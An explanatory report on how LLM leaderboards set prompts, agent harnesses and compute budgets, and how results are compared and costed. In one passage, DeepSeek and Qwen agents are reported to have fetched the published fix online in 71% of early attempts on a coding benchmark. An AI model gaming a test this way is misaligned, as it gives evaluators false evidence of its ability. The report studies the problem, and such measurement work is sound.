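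A benchmark's name does not fully identify the test. NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* lists two tasks built on the same ARC science questions. One of the tasks adds a chat template and by default gives no worked examples. The program's version matters too. EleutherAI's *Releases* reports that a bug in version 0.4.0 sometimes cut answers off too early.

HELM's MMLU leaderboard gives every model the same five worked examples per subject and publishes every prompt and prediction. Mai and Liang disclosed two cases where they could not keep the prompt identical. Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that did not follow its dialogue format, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

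UK AISI's Inspect logs the task, the model and its settings for each run, along with the full exchange and score for every question, so an outsider can find and rescore the answers that the grader misread. None of the three programs can record instructions that a company adds behind its interface.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard and what replaced it

Hugging Face published the Open LLM Leaderboard's methods and also ran every model itself. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* traces the leaderboard to a team that had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible. Every model therefore got the same questions in the same order, with the same version of lm-evaluation-harness, on the same hardware. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that results were public and permanent,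 so a developer could not withdraw a bad score.

A rule could be unfair even when it applied to every model. In the leaderboard's first version, the program treated a colon as the end of an answer on a mathematics test, which cut off models that explained their working. Several of these models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01-ai, scored zero. They did much better on the harder mathematics test in the second version, which Hugging Face launched in June 2024 with six new benchmarks and support for chat templates.

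Outsiders also had some trouble matching the published numbers. In the forum thread *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, Hugging Face identified the exact version of the code. A user who ran LLaMA-7B with it got 35.6% on MMLU, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3%, and asked whether the software had since changed.

The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Kearns reports that its creators considered it obsolete because its six benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic abilities that newer models were gaining. When it closed, the second version had results for 4,576 models, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* puts the total since 2023 at over 11,000. The results are still online. The leaderboard tested only models that Hugging Face could download, so it never measured the gap between these and proprietary models.

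The day after the closure, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face staff member, recommended several community leaderboards as successors. One user replied that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their own models. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026. A benchmark's creators specify the test in a file based on Inspect's format, and the site collects scores from individual model pages and keeps a history of changes. This spreads the work and the cost, but many people now run the tests, so the scores are comparable only if all of them follow the specification.

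### Whether a common prompt favours some models

Giving every model the same prompt can still favor some of them, because their developers may have trained them on similar prompts. *Augur* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to choose among five decisions about a product. It scored 73% with the prompt from its training but 0% with a generic prompt, because it gave answers outside the five permitted ones. The 0% score reflects a failure to follow the format and does not measure how well the model judges products.

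General-purpose models are less specialized, but they don't share a best prompt either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single prompt template and found that the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets.

Mai and Liang found that all eight proprietary models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open-weight models, 16 came within 2 points of their developers' figures. GPT-4 led Llama 3 70B by 6.9 points on the developers' figures and by 3.1 points on HELM.

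The common prompt may have lowered the proprietary models' scores. But their developers may also have picked prompts that raised the scores or, as with GPT-4 and PaLM 2, tested internal versions that outsiders couldn't use. Readers can't tell from the results which explanation is right. The possible effect of the prompt is a good reason to distrust a lead of 3 or 4 points under a single prompt, but not to dismiss a lead of 20.

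One remedy is to use several prompts and publish the average score and the range. Testing every question with three prompts takes three runs per model. Evaluators can do it in one run by assigning each question to one of the three prompts at random, with the same assignment for every model. The expected score is still the average over the three prompts, but the range is less certain because each prompt covers only a third of the questions. Averaging does not help a model that needs a format none of the prompts uses.

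Another remedy is to let developers choose the prompts or settings for their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the danger of this with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The main leaderboard for these models lets developers supply their own prompts. In a simulation, giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the ranking, which could happen without any intent to cheat. Artificial Analysis gives developers less freedom, using the same prompt for every model but accepting a developer's recommendation for temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

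A leaderboard that mixes open-weight and proprietary models should report two scores for each model. The ranking would use written answers to a common set of prompts, and a second column would give the model's score with its developer's recommended prompt. Developers would have to submit that prompt before they saw any results, or the column would reward whoever tried the most prompts. Many open-weight models have no developer willing to do this, so the evaluator would have to use the published chat template and recommended settings. The leaderboard should also publish the share of answers that the grader could not read, because a model that fails on format needs a different prompt before anyone can judge its knowledge.

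## Choosing the agent harness

A model usually receives one prompt per question in a question-and-answer test, but it can receive more than a hundred per task in an agent test, where the agent harness assembles each prompt. Giving every model the same task description therefore standardizes only a small part of the input.

### What the harness does at each step

As in the Django example, the harness carries out the model's requests one at a time. Before each step, it assembles the model's input from standing instructions, tool descriptions, the task, and some or all of the work so far. If the harness can't parse the model's reply, it may ask again or stop. Otherwise, it adds the result or error message to the history. When the history gets long, the harness may summarize or drop parts of it.

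Harnesses in everyday use work quite differently. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three of them. At each step, mini-SWE-agent sends the model about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode sends 7,000 and Claude Code sends 16,600. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while the other two add tools for searching and editing files. Those two also condense a long history, but mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, so an attempt ends when the history no longer fits in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. If a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode leaves the reply cut off.

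### Launch tables that mix harnesses

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the same week around the start of September 2026, each with a table of benchmark scores. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark for agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. A reader could easily conclude that Meta had the best coding model and that Anthropic was well behind.

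Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that the companies behind these tables had tested their own models under partly disclosed conditions and taken rivals' scores from public leaderboards and each other's announcements. Marie doesn't object to quoting a published score obtained under the same rules, but warns that a company may give its new model the newest harness and a lot of tuning, then compare the result with a rival's older score.

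Some scores for the same model differed widely between tables. Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's and Google's tables, but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6% in Anthropic's table, but 50.3% and 46.7% in Meta's. Opus 5 therefore leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Marie suspects differences in the harness, the tools, the budget, the scoring or the version of the benchmark, but the tables don't give enough detail to tell which.

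### Three designs

The simplest remedy is to run every model in the same harness, known as a locked harness. Differences in score then come from the models and chance, though the ranking holds only for that harness. Vals AI uses a locked harness for SWE-bench, a minimal one that gives models only a command line.

Another design is to run each model in its developer's own harness. This is closer to what customers get, but readers can't tell how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from the harness. It works best when the leaderboard lists exactly what ran. One of Snorkel AI's software-engineering leaderboards does this, giving the harness, its version and the reasoning effort for every entry. Even there, GPT-6 Astra ran at extra-high effort in version 0.153.3 of Codex and at medium effort in version 0.159.2, so the two entries differ in more than effort. Developers also change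 harnesses and models together. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces an update to Codex alongside the model.

The third design is a grid, in which every model runs in several harnesses. It shows whether the ranking depends on the harness, but each extra harness requires another full test. Some leaderboards do this for a single model. On LibraryDesignBench, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 45.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 44.1% in Codex.

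Whether a grid is worth its cost depends on how much the harness matters, and researchers have published very different answers.

### Evidence that the harness can outweigh the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the choice between models of similar ability. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H and define two variances:

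HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, with the model fixed

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models, with the harness fixed.

The variance of all the scores in a grid has three parts:

Var(B) = variance of the models' averages + variance of the harnesses' averages + interaction.

A model's average here is its mean score across all harnesses, and a harness's average is the mean score of all models run on it. The interaction is the part of a score that these averages don't account for, because some models gain more from a given harness than others do.

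Zhang and colleagues draw some of their evidence from public leaderboards, including SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks in four programming languages. Under one standard harness, SEAL, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and in Claude Code it scored 55.4%, 9.5 points more. The researchers acknowledge that public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so they also ran a controlled experiment.

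One study ran three models in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness never retried a failed tool call or shortened the history. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after an error.

| Tasks solved (%), average of two runs | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
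| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. The harness accounts for about 88% of the total variance in this table, the model for about 3%, and the interaction between them for a little under 10%.

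The paper also reports six ranking reversals among nine comparisons, each involving two models and two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a half-point difference, which is one task in one of the two runs.

### Checking the figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues also cite gaps of 34 to 48 points from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built HAL by running nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000 (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They found that only two of these benchmarks already had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

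Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models Zhang and colleagues cite, isn't among those nine, but it is on HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which confirms the gaps. Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialized coding harness and 34% with HAL's general-purpose one. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and that of o4-mini at low effort from 54% to 6%.

Scores on the same page contradict a further claim, that these gaps are much larger than the differences between models in either harness. In the coding harness alone, scores ranged from 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 72% for Sonnet 4.5 at high effort, a 48-point difference that matches the biggest harness gap. The test has only 50 tasks, and most entries come from one run.

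### Evidence that the harness usually matters less

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness changes a score more than repeating the run does. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two Qwen models that Liu and Han ran on their own hardware. They blocked internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others.

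No harness led consistently. On the hard tasks, each harness came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for first with the remaining model. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun, while switching models changed 26%.

The larger set allowed more precise comparisons. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as many instruction tokens per step.

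There were real exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because cut-off replies ended 34 of its attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 of 45 tasks in both runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the same model scored within 2 points in these two harnesses.

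*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight proprietary models on a much larger scale, using 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks. Each model ran three times in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own harness, and three times in its developer's harness. The researchers estimated the effects of the model and the harness separately, using a statistical model that allowed for each benchmark's difficulty. The estimated effects spanned a range of 0.451 across models and 0.087 across harnesses, so the range for models was 5.2 times as wide. Because each company's harness ran only that company's models, the data can't show how Claude would have done in Codex.

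Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found small differences in scores between harnesses but very large differences in token use. They ran two models through three open harnesses on 50 tasks. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. (Another table in the paper counts slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10.) But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. The ratio was about the same with MiniMax M2.5.

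The 40-fold gap in token counts overstates the difference in cost because the harnesses report tokens differently. OpenCode's total includes text that the model's host had already processed and stored, which companies usually charge much less for. When Liu and Han priced their own runs, the largest cost gap between harnesses was three- to fourfold, with GLM-5.3-Flash, and for some models it was under 10%.

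### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from running each harness only once. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so a 5-point gap from one run per harness may be due to chance alone. In their own first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant, and they would have reported it as a harness effect if they had seen only that run.

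A badly fitted adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can produce gaps of 34 or 48 points, which are too large to come from chance. Liu and Han describe a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A similar problem may explain the strangest scores on HAL, where o3 got 46% in one harness and 0% in the other. A score of zero from a capable model looks more like the result of a broken adapter than of a weak harness, although Kapoor and colleagues, who warn that harnesses can fail silently, say they modified theirs to prevent it.

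The choice of models matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues picked three models within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, which guarantees a small MV if the leaderboard is reliable. Shi and colleagues guaranteed a large MV by running GPT-5.4 next to the far weaker GPT-5 nano. In Liu and Han's experiment, the weakest model solved 11 of the hard tasks in Claude Code on its first run, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36.

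The choice of harnesses has the same effect. The controlled experiment included a deliberately minimal harness, and excluding it lowers the ratio of HV to MV from 7.8 to about 3.3. Liu and Han tested only finished products, whose developers had presumably already fixed the worst problems.

So the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. The choice of harness matters when comparing two frontier models with nearly equal scores, but it mostly doesn't when comparing a frontier model with a much smaller one.

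### A reversal between an open-weight and a proprietary model

A better harness can raise scores substantially without changing the ranking, for example by adding 10 points to every model. Two rows and two columns from the controlled experiment show what does change the ranking, using the proprietary GPT-5.4 and the open-weight GLM-5.1.

| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal harness | Full harness | Gain |
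|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4's lead | +2.5 | −2.0 | |

GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 is g₁ = 2.5 points in the minimal harness and g₂ = −2 points in the full one. Its average lead is a = (g₁ + g₂)/2 = 0.25 points, and the interaction between model and harness is d = (g₁ − g₂)/2 = 2.25 points. The two leads equal a + d and a − d, so they have opposite signs whenever |d| > |a|. The ranking reverses here because the models are almost level on average and GLM-5.1 gained 4.5 points more from the full harness than GPT-5.4 did.

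The reversal appeared in both runs. But the leads were only 2 or 3 tasks out of 100, so chance could still explain it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is far more misleading. GPT-5.4 in the full harness beats GLM-5.1 in the minimal one by 11 points, but with the harnesses swapped, GLM-5.1 wins by 10.5. Either company could have published accurate scores that showed its own model well ahead. Running every model in the same harness removes this problem, although the choice of harness can still help some models more than others.

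### Models trained on one harness

The interaction between model and harness is probably strongest when a developer has trained the model on particular tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the models they were built from varied far less.

gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is probably a case of this. OpenAI reported 62.4% for it on SWE-bench Verified, but its score on the SWE-bench leaderboard was 26%. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, looked through the leaderboard's logs and found that the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times. The harness had no such tool.

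Mavrin then gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b prompts with no tools defined and recorded which tools it tried to use anyway. After rebuilding those tools, Mavrin wrote a harness that exchanged messages in Harmony, the format OpenAI had used in training, instead of converting them to the usual format. In this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium, compared with the 60.7% and 53.2% OpenAI had reported.

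The high-effort figure is slightly inflated, since Mavrin repeated any attempt that ran out of context until the model gave a final answer. The medium-effort match is better evidence because it involved no such retries. Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, so their separate effects are unknown. Mavrin also didn't rerun the 120b model, so attributing its whole 36-point shortfall to the harness is a guess, though a reasonable one given the logs.

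However, developers' own harnesses don't always help. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

### Bash Only and the models it may disadvantage

The best-known locked harness is mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team uses for its Bash Only ranking. Bash is the program that runs the model's typed commands. The team uses one configuration for every model. It makes general fixes and clarifies the prompt, but doesn't tune the set-up to raise scores. The team also runs the tests itself, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new round of results because the companies hadn't reported their own.

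A small, public harness is easy to inspect and has less in it to favour any one model. But making it minimal is still a design choice, and it probably lowers scores most for models like gpt-oss, which were trained with other tools. Devstral Small 2, an open-weight model from Mistral, may be another example, as Mavrin lists it at 68% in its developer's harness and 56.4% on the SWE-bench leaderboard.

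Models that write at length can also fill their context window, because mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history. In one run of Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of the 45 hard tasks ended this way. The model also failed most of those tasks in the other harnesses, so it lost few points. For the strongest models there may be no penalty. Liu and Han cite a study in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with more tools, and at lower cost.

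The opposite mistake is to lock in a harness that does too much. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The grader was also flawed because it checked the form of an answer but not its content. When the team left the work to the model and graded the records against the truth, eight models that had scored almost the same ranged from 0.974 to 0, where 1 is perfect. A locked harness is useful for comparing models only if it leaves them the decisions the test is supposed to measure.

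### How the harness changes the open-weight gap

Shi and colleagues also selected 82 hard tasks, which they call Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them in two harnesses. Most of these models were newer, and this time some were open-weight. The table shows the three highest-scoring proprietary models and the three highest-scoring open-weight ones.

| Tasks solved (%) | Product harness | Terminus-2 |
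|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (proprietary) | 28.0, in Codex | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (proprietary) | 20.7, in Claude Code | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (proprietary) | 13.4, in Gemini CLI | 11.0 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 8.5, in Claude Code | 9.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 6.1, in Claude Code | 8.5 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 3.7, in Claude Code | 6.1 |

GPT-5.5, the best proprietary model, leads GLM 5.2 by 16 of 82 tasks with the product harnesses, but by only 8 when both models use Terminus-2. Each model tried each task only once per harness, so these numbers are rough. The open-weight models appear to do better in Terminus-2, but only by one or two tasks each.

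Neither column is perfectly fair. The proprietary models in the first column ran in their own companies' harnesses, while the open-weight ones ran in Anthropic's. Some open-weight developers now have their own harnesses. Zhipu AI, for example, says its harness for GLM-5.3 adds 2.4 points over Claude Code. In the second column, Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or the web, which Shi and colleagues say partly explains its lower scores.

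For a leaderboard that ranks both kinds of model, a locked harness is the best starting point, since mixing harnesses can create a 10-point lead even when the models are equally good. A second harness is worth adding where models score close together, because a modest interaction between model and harness can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues say the smallest useful grid is two models in two harnesses. If an open-weight model is designed for particular tools or a particular message format, the second harness should supply them, as a proprietary model's own product already does.

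Large gaps call for reading the logs instead. This takes much less work than running every model in a second harness, and a problem like 860 calls to a missing tool is hard to overlook.

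## Setting and reporting the compute budget

Even with a locked harness, evaluators must still decide how long a model may think, how many steps it may take and how many times it may try. These choices set the compute budget, which is the tokens, attempts, time or money a system may use on each task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low reasoning effort and 58 at maximum effort, while its average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. That 23-point rise is almost as large as the 26-point gap between Opus 5.5's best score and those of the leading open-weight models already available to download.

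### Ways to buy a higher score

The simplest way to raise a model's score is to turn up its reasoning effort. The model then writes more reasoning before it answers, and the customer pays for the extra tokens. The gain depends on the model and the test. Going from low to maximum effort added 29 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on version 5 of the index and 20 points on version 4.3. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20 points on version 5 and 10 on version 4.3.

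Higher effort occasionally lowers the total cost. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the agent must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098, both in the foundation's standard harness. At maximum effort, Astra finished games in fewer actions, so the harness called the model less often.

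An agent can also work for longer, but Epoch AI points out that the number of tokens grows much faster than the number of steps, because the harness resends the whole history at each step. If each step adds t tokens, a run of n steps sends about t × n²/2 tokens. With t = 2,000, 100 steps send about 10 million tokens and 200 steps send about 40 million. Most of these are cached tokens, which the model has already processed and which usually cost less.

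Another option is to make several attempts and submit the most common answer. This helps only when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the majority answer from three independent attempts is right 64.8% of the time. On one it gets right 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 35.2%.

In best-of-n, the system makes n attempts and a checker picks the one to submit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) defines the checker as a reward model, an AI system trained to score answers. A coding agent can run software tests instead.

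Leaderboards report repeated attempts in ways that are easy to confuse. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators often estimate it by averaging several runs, as Artificial Analysis does with five attempts at each physics problem in CritPt, which makes the estimate steadier without raising the expected score. Pass@k gives credit if any of k attempts is right. In best-of-n, a checker chooses one attempt to submit, and only that attempt counts. With k attempts, best-of-n can therefore at most equal pass@k, and only if the checker is perfect.

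### What four attempts are worth

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that solves a task half the time fails four independent attempts in a row with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With four attempts and a perfect checker, it therefore succeeds 93.75% of the time, using four times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, adds that real gains are often smaller because attempts resemble each other and checkers make mistakes.

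Attempts give similar results partly because some tasks are consistently hard for the model. Suppose a system still averages 50%, but solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Four attempts then solve 99.99% of the easy tasks and 34.39% of the hard ones, for an average of 67.2%. Most of the extra attempts go to tasks the system would have solved anyway.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a shortcut for estimating how many independent attempts a set of similar ones is worth:

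effective attempts ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the success of one attempt and another. In this example ρ is 0.64, so four attempts are worth about 1.4. The formula is admittedly crude, and using it here gives a success rate of 61% when the true figure is 67%.

A fallible checker costs more points. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, with the system submitting a random accepted answer. The probability that any one attempt is both right and accepted is a = τp, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). With N attempts, the system succeeds with probability

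(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The table uses a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Success with four attempts, for a system that averages 50% with one | Perfect checker | Fallible checker |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equally hard | 93.75% | 78.5% |
| Half the tasks easy, half hard | 67.2% | 60.7% |

More attempts can't fully make up for the checker's errors. As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, which is 82% on a task the system solves half the time but only 33% on one it solves a tenth of the time. On hard tasks, so many attempts are wrong that most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning, where an accepted answer was more likely to be wrong if the model had needed more attempts to produce it.

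The number of attempts also affects the accuracy of pass@k estimates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) showed that the simple formula, applied to the measured success rate, underestimates pass@k on average. In the earlier example of two successes in five tries, it gives a pass@2 of 0.64, while the counting formula gives 0.7. The bias is worse with fewer tries, which could hurt proprietary models if evaluators run them less often to save money. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, a coding model, took 200 samples per problem from open models and 20 from models behind an API. The counting formula removes the bias, but the API models' pass@1 on each problem is still about three times as noisy.

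### Equal tokens, money or time

Giving every model the same number of tokens favours large models, which do more computation per token, and models that divide text into fewer tokens. Evaluators must also decide how to count tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens. It counts an output token as two new input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) sets a target of 100 million tokens and counts cached tokens in full. It argues that on a logarithmic scale this only moves each agent's curve sideways. But the curves may move by different distances, which could change which agent leads at a given budget.

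Outsiders often can't see a proprietary model's reasoning and have to accept the company's token count. In experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats these counts as unreliable and matches the requested budget instead. However, a requested budget is only an upper limit, and models may use very different shares of it.

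Agents with the same limit on interactions can use very different numbers of tokens, so tokens should be counted too. In the game competition in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), every agent had the same limits on practice matches, but Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million tokens to win three gold medals, and GPT-6 Sol used 260 million to win four.

Giving each model the same dollar budget favours those with low prices, including many open-weight ones. Willison (2026) thought in August that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, might be the best value of any model. The size of the budget can also change which model scores higher. On the October index, GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored 55 at $1.27 a task, while Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 at $0.98. With a budget of $10 a task, Opus 5.5 led by 3 points.

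The money saved by using a cheaper model can go toward more attempts, but whether these make up for a lower success rate depends on the checker and the tasks. Suppose a $1 attempt by one model succeeds half the time, and a $4 attempt by another succeeds 75% of the time. With a budget of $4 for each model, the cheaper one wins easily under the best conditions in the table and loses by 14 points under the worst.

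Equal time limits favour whoever has the most hardware, because attempts can run in parallel. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) made this clear. It reports a test of a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of visual puzzles.

| o3 preview, December 2024 | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
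| Score on 100 hidden tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task, at later prices | $26 | $4,560 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computation but took only 11 times as long, so comparing the two by time alone would badly underestimate how much computation the extra 11.8 points required. Equal time is also a poor basis for comparison on mixed leaderboards, because a proprietary model's speed depends on the company's servers, while an open-weight model's speed depends on the hardware the evaluator or host uses.

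### Each system's maximum, with the cost shown

After the o3 test, ARC Prize required every result to include cost or a similar measure of efficiency. Letting each system spend as much as it can and publishing the cost favours developers who offer very expensive settings, because those settings take the top places. But unlike in an unlimited test without published costs, readers can see what the top places cost and ignore those they can't afford.

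Artificial Analysis mostly follows this rule. It lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow, though its agent tests limit the number of steps, for example to 500 per task in AA-Briefcase. Among the ten highest-scoring models on the October index, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1, both at maximum effort. A ranking by score alone would not show this more than thirteenfold difference.

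Equal cost is the most useful of the four rules for a leaderboard with both open-weight and proprietary models, provided the evaluator tests several effort levels. A score at maximum effort alone is of little use to a reader with a dollar to spend, as Opus 5.5's scores show. An equal token limit suits research on how well models use a fixed amount of text, and an equal time limit suits jobs with a deadline.

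### Why a dollar is an awkward unit

A proprietary model's cost on a leaderboard is normally its list price multiplied by the tokens it used. The list price includes the company's profit margin, or leaves out part of the company's costs if it is selling at a loss. ARC Prize uses retail prices because outsiders can look them up but can't see a company's internal costs.

Prices also change after the test. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported a cost of $6,677 for the smaller o3 run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. The page's latest note gives a price of $80 per million, which matches the other rows and would make this run cost about $8,900. The listed cost of the same run has therefore risen tenfold, and the table seems to mix prices from two dates.

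An open-weight model has no single price, because any company can host it. Artificial Analysis uses either the developer's own API price or the median price across hosts. A reader who picks the cheapest host may pay much less than the leaderboard figure, but may also get a different version of the service.

When a model runs on owned or rented hardware, the cost per token depends on how busy the hardware is. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $2. At a tenth of that load, they cost $20. A benchmark run can keep a server busy for hours, so the cost per token measured that way will be lower than what a small company pays when its staff send occasional requests.

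Caching makes costs uncertain for both open and proprietary models. Providers charge different amounts for cached text, and the share of text in the cache can vary from run to run. Artificial Analysis therefore calculates costs from live measurements of each model's typical caching rate instead of the rate during the Artificial Analysis test.

Leaderboards can best guard against these problems by publishing token counts alongside the cost, with new input, cached input and output listed separately. Readers can then recalculate the cost using their own prices. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has reported cost, time and output tokens per task separately.

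### Reading a plot of score against cost

Many leaderboards now plot score against cost per task. The cost axis is often logarithmic, so the step from $1 to $10 is as wide as the step from $10 to $100. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, lines connect one model's results at different reasoning levels, and they typically flatten as thinking time increases.

A result is on the frontier if no other result improves on its cost or score without being worse on the other. Astra's medium-effort result on ARC-AGI-3 is well off the frontier, because maximum effort scored 24 points more at about half the cost.

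Four results from the October index, by contrast, are all on the frontier if nothing else is on the plot.

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | $0.98 | 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | $1.27 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $6.24 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $10.04 | 58 |

The frontier shows what each extra point costs, but it doesn't identify a best model. Going from Opus 5.5 at low effort to Sol adds 20 points for 29 cents, while going from Sol to Opus 5.5 at maximum effort adds 3 points for $8.77. The second step would be a poor trade for most buyers, but it could be worth it for someone whose failed tasks cost hundreds of dollars each.

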